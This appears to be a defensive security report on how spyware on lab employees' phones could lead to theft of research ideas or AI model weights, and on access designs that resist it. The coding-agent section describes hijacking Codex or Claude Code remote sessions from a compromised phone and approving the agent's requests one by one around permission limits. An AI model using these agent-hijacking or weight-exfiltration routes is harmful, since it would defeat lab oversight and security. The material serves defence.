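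Lockdown Mode is the most promising of these, but Apple introduced it only in 2022, three years after the earliest traces of the campaign. It would also have had to stop the attack at the first message, because by the time the hidden web page loaded, the attackers already controlled the kernel and could probably have undone the mode's restrictions. If many of their targets had turned it on, the attackers were skilled enough to look for another way in.

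It is harder to judge whether memory tagging would have stopped the exploit chain. The kernel flaw let the exploit map memory it should never have received, and a processor may not flag an access through a mapping that the kernel has approved. The hardware bypass avoided the ordinary processor writes that tagging checks. Tagging would have had a better chance of stopping the chain earlier, in the process that handled the font.

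### The risk across a whole workforce

A small risk for each employee can add up to a large risk for the employer. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a phone compromise in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody's phone is compromised is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 63 per cent. For *n* people who each have a chance *p*, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

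If hardening cuts the individual risk to 0.01 per cent, the lab's risk falls to about 9.5 per cent. To get the lab's risk below 1 per cent, the individual risk would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent. These rates are illustrations, because nobody knows the real ones.

It is also a poor assumption that employees' phones are compromised independently of one another. An exploit chain that works on one phone will usually work on every phone with the same model, software and settings, and reusing it takes the attacker little extra effort. The assumption suits lost phones better, because one employee losing a phone does not make a colleague more likely to lose theirs.

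A lab could have the same average risk of 0.1 per cent per person, but with all of it coming from one possible event. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a state has a working exploit chain and uses it on the lab, and that each employee then has a 10 per cent chance of infection. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is now only about 1 per cent, far below 63 per cent, but an attack would infect about 100 phones at once. The average is still one infected phone a year. Because an attack is expected only about once in 100 years, several years without an incident would be very little evidence that the lab is safe.

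Mixing iPhones and Android phones would limit how many employees a single exploit chain could reach. It would not help much if the attackers needed only one phone, because they could pick an employee whose phone matched the chain they had.

Reducing the number of people whose phones matter is more effective. If only 20 of the 1,000 employees can reach a secret, and attackers pick their victims at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 phones is compromised is about 2 per cent at the original individual rate. A capable state would identify the 20 and concentrate on them, so their individual risk would be higher than their colleagues'. But giving 20 people new phones, strict settings and regular checks would also be much easier than doing so for all 1,000.

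## Threat notifications and phone-scanning tools as early warning

No setting makes a phone safe from a well-prepared state, so a lab also needs a way to find out when a phone has been attacked. Apple, Google or WhatsApp may warn an employee, or the lab can scan its phones with commercial software. Both methods miss many attacks. A warning from Apple is still reason enough to replace a phone at once, but an alarm from a routine scan of thousands of phones may well be false.

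### What the warnings assert

Apple describes its threat notifications as high-confidence alerts that someone has individually targeted the user with mercenary spyware. It relies only on its own intelligence and investigations, which it says can never give certainty. Since 2021 it has sent notifications several times a year, to users in more than 150 countries in total.

Apple shows the warning on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings, emails it to the addresses linked to the Apple Account, and displays a banner when the user signs in to its account website. Apple added the on-phone alert in August 2026 to make the warning harder to overlook, according to Malwarebytes' *Apple now uses iPhone alerts for targets of mercenary spyware* (2026). Scammers can imitate the email, so Apple advises users to check for the banner themselves. In a real notification, Apple never asks anyone to open a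 link or file, install an app or give a password. Checking from a different device is safer, because spyware that controls the phone could read the password as the user types it and might be able to hide the warning.

Apple does not tell the recipient what it detected, who was behind the attack or whether the attack succeeded, because details could help spyware makers avoid detection. That is sensible, but it leaves the recipient's experts with no server name, date or file to look for.

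Google has been more open about whose spyware was used. In December 2025 it warned the holders of several hundred accounts in countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and named Intellexa as the vendor, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Apple, Google Warn of State Spyware Attacks Worldwide*. WhatsApp warns users when it finds that they were attacked through its service. In January 2025 it notified about 90 users whom it believed Paragon's customers had targeted with Graphite spyware. Each company knows mainly about attacks on its own products, so an iPhone user attacked through WhatsApp might get a warning from WhatsApp but not from Apple.

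No published data show how many recipients had infected phones. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) says forensic checks have confirmed infections in many cases, in countries including India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. In Serbia, a local group documented at least 14 notifications to students, activists and an opposition politician. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one of them led Citizen Lab to the Pegasus infection it confirmed in September 2026, when it was still examining the other cases. These results show that the warnings are often right, but people who ask for a forensic check may differ from those who don't.

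### Germany's response in October 2026

Apple's autumn 2026 round of notifications began on 29 October. Gulf News' *Apple warns iPhone users in 99 countries over spyware attacks* takes its figure of 99 countries from the notification that the Lebanese filmmaker Radwan Mortada received. The recipients in Germany included members of parliament and of the federal government. *Several German lawmakers and foreign policy staff received Apple warnings on spyware* (Smalley, 2026) cites a Der Spiegel report that some of them were part of a delegation that had toured Asia with Chancellor Friedrich Merz.

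Within 24 hours, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) told recipients in writing to assume their phones were infected and replace them immediately. The BSI had not found spyware on the phones. It said it did not know whether the notifications meant "actual compromises or merely signal attempted attacks", according to Hindustan Times' *Germany warns prominent public figures about possible iPhone hack*.

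The advice makes sense even if most of the phones were clean. Suppose only one recipient in ten had an infected phone and each replacement cost $1,000. The government would then spend $10,000 for each infected phone it removed, a small expense compared with the harm of a spy listening to a minister's meetings. Getting proof could take weeks, and a forensic examination might never provide it.

Outsiders still know very little about the attack. The Financial Times reported that the attackers used a zero-click flaw and needed only the targets' phone numbers, and that officials believed a state was almost certainly behind it (summarised in Business Today's *iPhone spyware alert*). Apple has not confirmed this. The Vietnamese news site Soha noted that nobody had published a technical analysis of an affected phone.

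### How an employer finds out

Apple does not describe any notice to a recipient's employer, so a lab usually depends on the employee to report a notification.

The German case may be a partial exception, because *Angriff auf Abgeordneten-iPhones*, from a German site for iPhone users, says Apple informed the federal government. A news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *ARD* (2026) quotes the digital minister as saying the BSI had written to everyone affected. Neither report explains how the BSI knew who they were. The BSI also publicly asked recipients to contact it, which suggests its list may have been incomplete. A private company can't count on Apple alerting its security team.

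A lab therefore has to make reporting easy. Staff need to know whom to contact at any hour, and that a report will not count against them. This should include warnings on personal phones, which are the most likely to go unreported. If employees have linked their work email addresses to their Apple Accounts, the lab can also set its mail system to flag messages from Apple's notification address, though it should tell staff it is doing so.

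It may be worth asking staff to also report warnings their relatives receive. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) quotes iVerify's account of notifications sent to a limousine driver in Australia and, in Ottawa, to the children of a bus driver and a stay-at-home mother. iVerify says none of them had an obvious connection to anyone worth spying on, and concludes that the threat now reaches people with no reason to expect it. The limousine driver is a poor example, because drivers overhear their passengers. The children's cases are harder to explain, though an attacker could be interested in a relative or have the wrong phone number.

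Apple's notifications also leave out a large class of attacks. Help Net Security reports that iVerify's researchers knew of no notification to any device on which they had confirmed a DarkSword or Coruna infection. According to Starks, this suggests that Apple may focus too much on states and well-known spyware vendors. However, Apple only promises to warn people who are individually targeted with mercenary spyware. If a thief infects whoever loads an advert and steals an employee's passwords, Apple will probably not warn that employee. Notifications are not a dependable warning of state attacks either. Apple had been sending them for over a year when Kaspersky discovered Triangulation, but Kaspersky's first warning came from its own network monitoring.

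### What scanning software can see on an iPhone

Mobile threat defence is commercial software that looks for signs of compromise on an organisation's phones. On a laptop, security software can usually inspect running programs and search the disk. On an iPhone, the sandbox confines a security app like any other, so it has to infer an attack from indirect evidence, some of which the phone collects for repairing faults:

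| Evidence | What it can show | Why an attack may not appear there |
|---|---|---|
| Crash logs | Which program failed and what it was doing, which may point to an exploit | A reliable exploit may crash nothing, and attackers can delete the logs |
| Diagnostic files | Which programs ran, what errors they had and sometimes how much data they sent | The phone keeps many records only briefly, and spyware can imitate ordinary programs |
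| Configuration | The iOS version, management profiles, added certificates and security settings | An exploit need not change any setting |
| Network traffic | Connections to servers that researchers have linked to spyware | Attackers can use new servers, and encryption hides the content |

*If Apple says your iPhone was targeted by mercenary spyware* (Shapira, 2026) describes how a product from Jamf, the phone management company, uses this evidence. The product collects logs, crash reports and configuration data remotely, without removing Apple's restrictions or exposing personal content. It then compares them with known traces of spyware such as Pegasus and Predator, and with patterns of suspicious behaviour. Checking for suspicious patterns could in principle catch previously unknown spyware, but it is also more likely to raise false alarms, because ordinary faults can look suspicious,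 as in the dispute over iVerify's NICKNAME crashes.

Jamf's researchers also found that Predator stops if Developer Mode, a setting for people who write and test apps, is on, presumably because the phone might belong to a researcher. Shapira therefore recommends turning the setting on for phones that Jamf's product is monitoring, where it also gives the product more diagnostic data. It should stay off on any other phone, because it exposes more of the phone to attack. This defence may not work for long, since Predator's developers can read the advice and remove the check.

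### What the scans miss

A scan must run while the evidence still exists. DarkSword can take passwords and cryptocurrency wallets within minutes and then erase itself, according to the security company Lookout, which helped investigate it. A weekly scan would catch such an attack only if some trace outlasted the spyware. Help Net Security adds that some of DarkSword's traces last only briefly, and that a restart or an update can remove both the running malware and the evidence.

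This conflicts with the usual advice to restart and update phones often. An employer that enforces both will have fewer infected phones but may learn less about the infections it had. For most staff this trade-off makes sense, because preventing an attack matters more than having a record of it. For the few people with the most sensitive access, a lab could collect a diagnostic file just before each planned update and store it off the phone. Investigators could then search the old files whenever someone publishes the traces of new spyware.

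Stored files would have helped detect Triangulation, because no scanner could look for its traces before June 2023. They can still mislead, because an implant that controls the kernel could alter the logs before anyone collects them. A clean result means only that the software found nothing it recognised in the records collected from the phone.

### How common infections are

iVerify's 2026 report gives a rate of 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 monitored consumer iOS devices, according to Help Net Security. Starks gives the same number per 1,000 scans, as does Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*. The difference matters if people scan their phones more than once, because a worried owner might run ten scans in the time that a relaxed one runs none.

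Companies had a lower rate, 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans. iVerify attributes this to enforced updates, detection on the phone and network controls. Its co-founder Rocky Cole told Smalley that an average Fortune 500 company has about 65 infections a year. At the company rate, 65 infections would correspond to about 93,000 scans. A lab that scanned 5,000 phones once each would expect three or four infections.

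These figures describe phones that somebody chose to scan, so they cannot be applied directly to other phones. People who look for a spyware check may have a reason to worry or may just be unusually careful. Cole would not give the exact number of consumer devices iVerify had tested, but said it was in the hundreds of thousands.

iVerify's own earlier figures show how much the choice of phones can matter. In December 2024 it reported 2.5 Pegasus infections per 1,000 devices. By 2026, only about a quarter of its detections involved mercenary spyware such as Pegasus. If that share holds for consumers, the rate for such spyware was about 0.27 per 1,000, roughly a ninth of the Pegasus rate two years before. Governments are unlikely to have cut back that much. A better explanation is that many of the earlier users were prominent people who already suspected spyware, while the number of ordinary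 consumers using the free checks has since quadrupled.

Cole draws a different lesson from the same change. He had expected the overall infection rate to fall as more ordinary people joined, but Starks reports that it held relatively steady in 2026. If the new users started at lower risk, their risk must have risen. The leaked exploit kits make this plausible. But researchers disclosed both kits only in March 2026, and earlier scans may have missed infections that iVerify can now recognise. If so, better detection would make the rate look steadier than it was.

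iVerify also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Cole says companies should stop focusing on VIPs and assume that everyone in the organisation faces the problem, which would greatly increase the number of phones they pay to protect. iVerify's chief product officer, Parker (2026), in *Half-Click Attacks*, recommends a fully updated phone together with detection software on it. Against DarkSword and Coruna, the update does most of the work, and it is free.

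### Why a large scan raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a lab has 5,000 phones, of which five are infected. This is close to iVerify's consumer rate. The lab uses a test that catches 60 per cent of infections and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of clean phones. Both percentages are invented for the example. One scan of every phone would give these results on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
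|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clean | 10 | 4,985 | 4,995 |
| Total | 13 | 4,987 | 5,000 |

The test wrongly flags only one clean phone in 500, but ten of its 13 alarms are false because there are almost a thousand times as many clean phones as infected ones. In general, if a share *p* of phones is infected, and the test catches a share *s* of infections and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean phones, the share of alarms that are real is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In this example, that share is about 23 per cent.

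When a lab compares products, the number of false alarms matters as well as the number of infections caught. If this test caught all five infected phones, a third of its alarms would be real. If it still caught only three but wrongly flagged a tenth as many clean phones, three-quarters of its alarms would be real. Catching more infections still matters, because the test in the original example leaves two infected phones in use, but a security team that spends most of its time on false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

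Frequent scanning adds to the security team's work. If each weekly scan raised ten new false alarms, the team would have to examine about 520 a year. In practice, scans would often flag the same phones for the same harmless fault, which the team could learn to recognise.

A threat notification changes these odds substantially. Suppose 100 people who received one take the same test, and half of their phones are infected. The test flags 30 of the 50 infected phones and probably none of the clean ones, so a positive result is almost certainly correct. But 20 of the roughly 70 phones that pass, or about 29 per cent, are infected, so a recipient whose phone passes should still replace it.

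The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about iVerify's infection rate. A test that wrongly flagged one clean phone in 1,000 would report about one infection per 1,000 phones even if none were infected. Help Net Security calls the estimate conservative, and iVerify says it has confirmed individual infections, but the reliability of its published rate depends on how reliable those confirmations are.

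### What to do after a warning

Once an employee has confirmed that a notification is genuine, the lab has to protect its systems without destroying the evidence. Shapira quotes a colleague's advice to treat a notification on a work phone as a security incident "from the first minute". Access Now, a digital rights group, says the notification is like a fire alarm, and you still need the fire brigade. Its helpline advises activists, journalists and other members of civil society, so a lab should arrange its own forensic help in advance. The following order of steps also suits a scan result that an expert takes seriously.

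1. Replace the phone. The employee stops using it and hands it to the security team without wiping it. The new phone should be a recent model with current software and Lockdown Mode on, and the team should set it up from scratch. A new phone with the same number is still easy to find. Ragıp Soylu, the reporter in Turkey who received a notification in October, said it was his third that year, according to Soha.

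2. Preserve the evidence before anyone restarts or updates the old phone. Turning on Lockdown Mode also restarts it, so that has to wait too. Shapira recommends a specialist forensic collection, because an ordinary backup leaves out much of what investigators need. The team should keep the phone charged, cut off from networks and away from conversations, since its microphone may still be recording. If no expert is available soon and the employee has no other phone, updating it at once is the better choice.

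3. Revoke sessions and credentials from a clean device. Changing a password on the infected phone could hand the new one straight to the attacker. A new password may also leave existing logins open, so administrators should end every active session, remove devices they don't recognise and replace any keys or certificates stored on the phone. One person can begin this as soon as the phone is offline, while another collects the evidence.

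4. Check close colleagues. Citizen Lab recommends that the family and collaborators of anyone who receives a notification also have their phones screened. In a lab, the obvious candidates are people on the same project and those who message the employee most. If investigators find a server address or other trace on the first phone, they can search for it on the others and in the network records. A specific trace raises far fewer false alarms than a general scan.

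5. Review what the account touched. The team should look for unfamiliar devices, unusual downloads, new access keys and changes to the ways of recovering the account. A notification does not say when an infection began, so the review should go back as far as the logs allow. It may not be easy to spot the intruder. Brad Arkin, a former chief trust officer at Salesforce, told Help Net Security that a login with an employee's stolen credentials "would look like normal activity". The team will need the employee's help to work out which logins were really theirs.

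## What an attacker gains from a lab employee's phone

An attacker who fully controls a researcher's phone can steal research ideas directly from it, but a frontier model's weights are on the lab's servers. To reach them, the attacker has to use the phone to obtain a login or an approval, or to trick or pressure somebody into helping. How far the attacker gets depends mostly on what the lab lets staff do from their phones.

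An attacker who controls the kernel, as the Triangulation attackers did, can read whatever the apps can read, listen through the microphone, send messages without the owner noticing, use software to press buttons, and draw anything on the screen. An iPhone has a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, which checks the owner's face or fingerprint and holds some cryptographic keys that it never releases. The attacker can't copy those keys or fake the owner's face, but can wait for the owner to look at the phone and pass the check.

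### Weights are large and ideas can be small

Triangulation's microphone module records for three hours by default. At 16 kilobits a second, that much speech takes up about 22 megabytes. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would send the recording in under two seconds and the weights in about 44 hours.

RAND points out that the size of the weights makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full weights, so a lab can let staff use them through an interface that resists copying. To steal the weights, an attacker needs an account that the servers accept, permission to copy the weights, and a way to move terabytes out before anyone stops the transfer. A compromised phone can help the attacker get the account and sometimes the permission, but it hardly helps with the transfer, which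 would go straight from the lab's servers to the attacker's.

Stealing an idea requires much less access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An attacker could learn the core of such an idea from a meeting, without touching the lab's servers.

Other ideas are too detailed to learn by eavesdropping. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, so the attacker would need access to the code itself. But 50,000 lines at 40 characters each take up only two megabytes, so copying them would be far harder to notice than copying weights.

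### Logging in as the employee

Many companies ask for a password and a second proof of identity, which often comes from the phone. If the proof is a code sent by text message, the attacker can read it on the phone. An authenticator app instead shares a secret number with the login server, and every 30 seconds each combines that number with the time to calculate the same six-digit code. An attacker who copies the secret can calculate the codes on another computer, even after the employee replaces the phone, until the lab issues a new secret.

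With a push approval, the login server sends a request to an app on the phone, the employee taps "Approve", and the app sends a reply, usually signed with a key stored on the phone. The signature proves only that the reply came from that phone. An attacker who controls the phone can start a login elsewhere, hide the notification and use software to press the button, so the owner never sees the request.

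Some systems show a number on the login page and ask the employee to type it into the phone. This stops people from approving a login they didn't start, but an attacker who started the login can see the number and enter it on the phone. Requiring a face or fingerprint is a better obstacle because the attacker has to wait for the owner. But the owner relies on the screen to know what the check is for, so an implant could display a request to unlock a banking app and use the owner's face to approve a login at the lab.

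A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website sends a random number, the phone signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. A fake website can't reuse that signature on the real one, so passkeys protect very well against phishing. They don't help when the attacker controls the phone that does the signing.

Many passkeys also sync through a cloud account, so they work on all the owner's devices. A key that syncs has to leave the device in some form, so an implant that reads the keychain, as TriangleDB did, may be able to copy it. The attacker might instead use the passcode and confirmation codes that pass through the phone to add another device to the cloud account. Syncing can also copy a work passkey from the employee's laptop to a personal phone that the lab doesn't manage, if both use the same cloud account.

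An attacker who steals a session token can skip the login. Help Net Security warns that passwords or tokens from a personal phone could open company services if the employee uses the phone for work email, messaging or remote access. The attacker can also send traffic through the phone, so it comes from the employee's usual device and network. A chat app's token may open only that app, but many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens many services.

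Account recovery can let an attacker who controls an employee's phone bypass a stronger login. A lab might require a hardware security key, a separate physical device that proves identity without releasing its secret. But if an employee who loses the key can get back in with an emailed link or a texted code, so can the attacker. A help desk that verifies the request by calling the employee's usual number would be calling the phone the attacker controls.

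All these routes give the attacker only what the employee's account can open without a further check. If the servers that hold the weights accept only company computers and a physical key, the attacker can get into email and chat but not those servers. In China's unproven account of the National Time Service Center case, a login stolen from an administrator's phone was enough to control an office computer.

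### Approving a change or a request

Software companies often require a second person to approve each change to shared code, and reviewers can give that approval from phone apps. An attacker who controls a reviewer's phone could approve a malicious change, but would usually need another account to submit it. If the change is accepted, the code runs with the permissions of the system that uses it. On a training cluster, these may include read access to the model weights.

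Access requests can offer a more direct route. When someone asks for permission to read a storage area, the person responsible gets a notification and can grant it with one tap. An attacker would need an account from which to make the request and the phone of someone with the power to approve it, and a junior researcher may not have that power.

### Steering a coding agent

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on a computer. In 2026 users could steer at least two, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, from a phone. OpenAI added Codex to the ChatGPT phone app on 14 May, when more than 4 million people were using Codex each week, according to OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) gives the example of starting a task on a computer at home and approving the final output in a coffee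 shop.

OpenAI's *Remote connections* explains that a user can start Codex tasks, approve commands and read terminal output from a phone, while the agent uses the connected computer's files, credentials and permissions. If the user has also connected a remote development machine, the agent can run commands there. An attacker who controls the phone therefore doesn't need to steal the computer's credentials, because the agent can already use them.

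OpenAI says the sandbox and the approval rules still apply. The sandbox helps if it keeps the agent away from anything sensitive. The approval rules help much less, because the approval requests appear on the phone the attacker controls. Anthropic doesn't let users select Claude Code's "Bypass permissions" mode from the phone app, but an attacker can get around this by approving the agent's requests one at a time.

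The attacker can't simply switch these features on from the phone. For Codex, the user has to start the setup on the computer and scan a QR code. Claude Code's Remote Control feature links the phone to a session on the user's own computer, and the user has to start it there unless they have set it to connect automatically. On Anthropic's business plans, an administrator has to allow the feature first. The computer must also be on. An attacker would have to find an employee who already uses one of these features, and the lab may forbid them on research machines.

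Anthropic offers a further check called Trusted Devices, which is off by default. It limits Remote Control to enrolled devices and requires a sign-in from the past 18 hours, which the user can renew with a face scan, a fingerprint or a passkey. This would stop someone who had copied a login to a different device. It does much less against an attacker who has compromised the enrolled phone, who can steer the agent without another sign-in until the 18 hours run out.

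The attacker risks being seen, because Remote Control keeps the conversation in sync between the phone and the computer, and an employee at the desk could notice strange instructions. But people mostly use these features when they are away from the computer, and the attacker can tell when that is from the phone's location. Anthropic also stores a transcript of the session on its servers, which could help investigators afterwards.

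Agents could also weaken the rule that a second person must approve code. If an agent submits changes under its own name, and the lab counts the employee who gave it the task as an independent reviewer, an attacker who controls that employee's phone can have the agent write a change and then approve it as the employee.

### Reading messages and listening to meetings

The attacker can use the employee's access to read their chat, email and shared documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that chat logs and email attachments may contain discussions of insights, and that researchers may keep copies of code and notes on personal devices. Drafts of papers and conference talks can also describe unpublished work. A phone connected to a Claude Code session can show the latest code changes even if the employee has never saved any code on the phone.

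An internal AI assistant could be even more useful to an attacker if staff can reach it from their phones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to a whole codebase may show users material from projects they are not allowed to open. The attacker could then learn other teams' ideas by asking the assistant questions.

An attacker can also use the phone's microphone to record what staff say in meetings but don't write down, such as arguments for and against an approach and reports of failed experiments. This information may save a rival months of work.

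Contacts and location data help the attacker choose the next target by showing who works with whom and who visits which building, though they contain few research ideas.

Messages can also help an attacker reach the weights if somebody has pasted a password or an access key into them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 5.5 in every 1,000 GitHub commits (saved changes to code) contained unprotected secrets. There is little reason to think people are more careful in private chats.

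### Coercion and impersonation

An attacker can threaten to publish any intimate photographs, medical messages or evidence of debts on an employee's phone. Blackmail can also start with something minor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how spies persuade someone to take a small improper step, then reveal that it was a major breach and threaten to report it. An attacker could use messages on the phone to work out which favour the employee is likely to grant.

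A coerced employee can do things that an attacker can't do through the phone, such as touching a hardware security key or walking into a secure room. Coercion is therefore one of the few methods that could get past strong login controls. But it is slow, and it is risky for the attacker because the employee may tell the lab about both the compromised phone and the attack.

Impersonation is quicker. The attacker can write to colleagues from the employee's real account, copy the style of earlier messages and delete the replies before the owner sees them. The attacker could also use recordings of calls to imitate the employee's voice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that remote work removes some informal checks, such as asking a colleague across the room whether they really sent an email. If the recipient checks by messaging the same phone, the attacker can reply.

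### How directly each path leads to the weights

The first path in the table leaves the attacker the fewest further steps. On every path, the attacker must also transfer terabytes from the lab's servers without being stopped.

| Path from the phone | What it gives the attacker | Second failure needed to reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a coding agent | Commands on a work computer | The agent's computer or account can copy the weights, and the lab accepts approvals from the phone |
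| Stolen login or session token | The employee's accounts | The servers accept the login without a company computer or physical key, and the account can copy the weights |
| Account recovery | A new login | Recovery is weaker than the normal login, and the new login gives the same excessive access |
| Approving an access request or code change | A permission, or code that runs inside the lab | One approval is enough, or the attacker also controls the account that made the request |
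| Impersonation | A colleague's trust | The colleague grants access without checking in person or through another device |
| Coercion | An insider's help | One insider can copy the weights alone |
| Chat, email and documents | Ideas, and perhaps passwords | Somebody has put a working credential in a message or document |
| Microphone, contacts and location | Ideas, and help in choosing targets | Another path succeeds, or somebody reads a usable credential aloud |

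The order of the table is a judgement, because no public case shows an attacker going from a lab employee's phone to model weights. The order would also vary by employee. Approvals would rank higher for an employee who grants access to the weights, and the agent would rank last for one who had never connected an agent.

For an attacker seeking ideas, the order is almost reversed. The microphone and messages matter most, and if the lab allows staff to discuss sensitive work on or near their phones, the attacker can exploit them without a second security failure.

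An attacker could also combine several paths. They might learn from messages on a researcher's phone which colleague approves access to the weights and when that colleague will be travelling. They could then send a request from the researcher's account while the colleague has only a phone to check it with.

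## Designing access so that a compromised phone does not expose model weights

A lab can keep a compromised phone from exposing its model weights by ensuring that no phone, however hardened, is enough to gain access to them. One exploit chain can infect many employees' phones at once, so this has to hold for any number of phones together. Staff can still use their phones for alerts, calls and ordinary messages, but not to log in to the systems that hold the weights or to approve anything those systems do.

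With this rule, the lab doesn't have to estimate how likely a phone is to be infected, which nobody can do well. RAND takes a similar approach to attackers in general. From the third of its five security levels for model weights up, a lab has to assume that attackers have access or abilities it did not expect. RAND adds that measures against dishonest employees also work against outsiders who get into an employee's devices. An attacker who controls a researcher's phone can usually do less than a dishonest researcher, so a lab that has prepared for dishonest researchers has already dealt with much of the problem.

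### Logging in without the phone

A hardware security key plugs into the employee's computer and, when the employee touches it, signs each login much as a passkey does. An attacker who controls the phone can't copy the key's secret or approve the login.

Many hardware keys also work with phones, and an employee who uses one to log in on an infected phone gives the attacker access to the resulting session. The servers should reject all connections from phones. They should also reject passkeys stored on phones, which people can use to log in on a laptop by scanning a QR code. A hardware key can present a certificate from its manufacturer when an employee registers it, so the lab can accept only the key models it issues.

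Most security keys have no screen, so a touch proves that somebody was there but not what they meant to approve. Requiring frequent touches limits how much an attacker can do with each one. RAND's second level requires a new touch for every sensitive action, or for any action more than about 60 seconds after the last touch.

Official guidance is less strict about phones. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) calls hardware keys the most effective option but accepts passkeys too. A separate CISA fact sheet ranks login methods by how well they resist phishing and similar attacks, and puts FIDO, the standard behind both hardware keys and passkeys, above app approvals and one-time codes. This ranking makes sense for phishing, but it doesn't cover an attacker who controls the phone that holds the passkey. Yubico's *Raising the security bar for critical infrastructure* notes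 that US government standards allow synced passkeys at the second level of login assurance, even though the private key is copied to the cloud. This is a real weakness, though Yubico has an interest in pointing it out because it sells hardware keys.

RAND's wording, "FIDO authentication/hardware security keys", could also cover a passkey on a phone. A lab could therefore follow all this guidance and still let a phone give access to its weights. For systems that hold weights, it should accept only hardware security keys that are separate from the phone.

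### Tying the session to a managed computer

The server also needs to verify which computer is logging in. Modern work computers have a security chip that can create a private key and never release it. If the server requires a signature from this chip as well as from the hardware key, a login from an unknown computer fails even if all the other credentials are correct.

This keeps out personal computers too. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

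An ordinary session token, issued at login, works for anyone who holds it. If the token is bound to one computer's private key, that key has to sign the requests sent with it, so an attacker who copies the token to another machine can't produce the signatures.

Binding access to a particular computer does not help if an attacker can send commands through that computer, for example by using a compromised phone to control a coding agent running on it. The lab should therefore turn off remote control from phones on every computer that can reach the systems holding the weights.

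### Recovering an account in person

An employee who loses a key should not be able to recover the account through the phone. The lab can issue each employee two keys and store the spare in an office safe. Someone who has lost both goes to the security desk, where staff check an identity document and a colleague confirms the person's identity.

A remote employee might have to travel to an office to get a new key, which is inconvenient but rare. A video call is a poor substitute, since the attacker may have hours of recordings of the employee's voice. The lab can also tell the employee's manager that it has issued a new key, and block that key from anything that affects the weights for a day so that the real employee has time to object.

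### Two people, two computers

Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. When people give that approval in a chat app, the record often shows only that someone tapped a symbol under a message. The message may not describe the action accurately, and the approver's phone may have been infected.

A stronger system turns each request into an exact statement, such as "Copy the weights of model M from server A to server B, once, before 18:00 today." The requester and the approver each see this statement on their own managed computer and sign it with their own hardware key. The server acts only if both signatures match the statement. If an attacker changes server B to server C after the first person has signed, that person's signature no longer matches and the server refuses the request. A request from a coding agent should count as coming from the person who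 runs the agent, so that person can't also approve it.

Exceptions can undo these protections. RAND warns against a "force submit" option, other ways of reaching the files directly, and flaws that let someone skip approval. It recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, and that making a full copy of the weights require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

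An administrator who controls the approval software might be able to switch the rule off. For a lab's most sensitive secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend threshold cryptography, which splits a key among several people so that nobody holds all of it.

A simplified version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5. The lab takes the line that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and rises by 3 with each step to the right, and gives three people one point each: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Lines through any one of these points can cross the axis at any height, so a single point reveals nothing about the secret. Any two points determine the line and reveal the 5. Real systems do the same kind of arithmetic with enormous numbers. Any two of the three people can unlock the weights together, so the lab keeps access if one of them loses a share.

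### No standing right to read the weights

The lab can let only the software that runs the model read the weights, and give people only an interface to that software. RAND rules out direct reading, even by authorised users, at its third security level and above.

The interface needs careful design. A function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but a user can call it again and again until every weight has come out. RAND describes three safer arrangements:

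- Staff use functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns text.
- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server that can send out very little data.
- Researchers work freely on a computer with no network connection, in a room that nobody may bring storage devices into or take them out of.

RAND suggests limiting access to the secure server to 100 people and access to the isolated computer to 50, and allowing only 20 people to copy the weights.

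Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving administrators powerful rights only for a stated task and a limited period, after which the system removes those rights. If a researcher needs special access for one hour in a 40-hour week, an attacker who breaks in at a random time during that week has a 1-in-40 chance of finding it active. A patient attacker can wait for that hour, so the lab still needs the second approver.

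### What a limit on outbound data buys

If a model's weights take up 2 TB and the lab lets no more than 50 GB a day leave the systems that hold them, copying all the weights out takes at least 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 days. That limit averages about 4.6 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections.

With a limit of 50 GB a day, copying a 2 TB model would take 40 days, but that delay helps only if someone is monitoring the transfers. The Triangulation attackers had access to phones at Kaspersky for at least three years. In three years, the same limit would let out about 55 TB, or 27 copies of the model.

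The thief may also need less than 2 TB. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is cut down to four bits. If the lab stores its weights in 16 bits each, a four-bit copy takes up only 500 GB. These are the times for RAND's example limits as well as the 50 GB a day:

| Limit on outbound data | Full copy, 2 TB | Four-bit copy, 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB a day | 40 days | 10 days |
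| 50 GB a month (RAND level 5) | 40 months | 10 months |
| 5 per cent of the full weights a year (RAND level 4) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1 per cent of the full weights a year (RAND level 3, some interfaces) | 100 years | 25 years |

Many models consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size. A quarter of the four-bit copy is 125 GB, which an attacker could steal in two and a half days at 50 GB a day.

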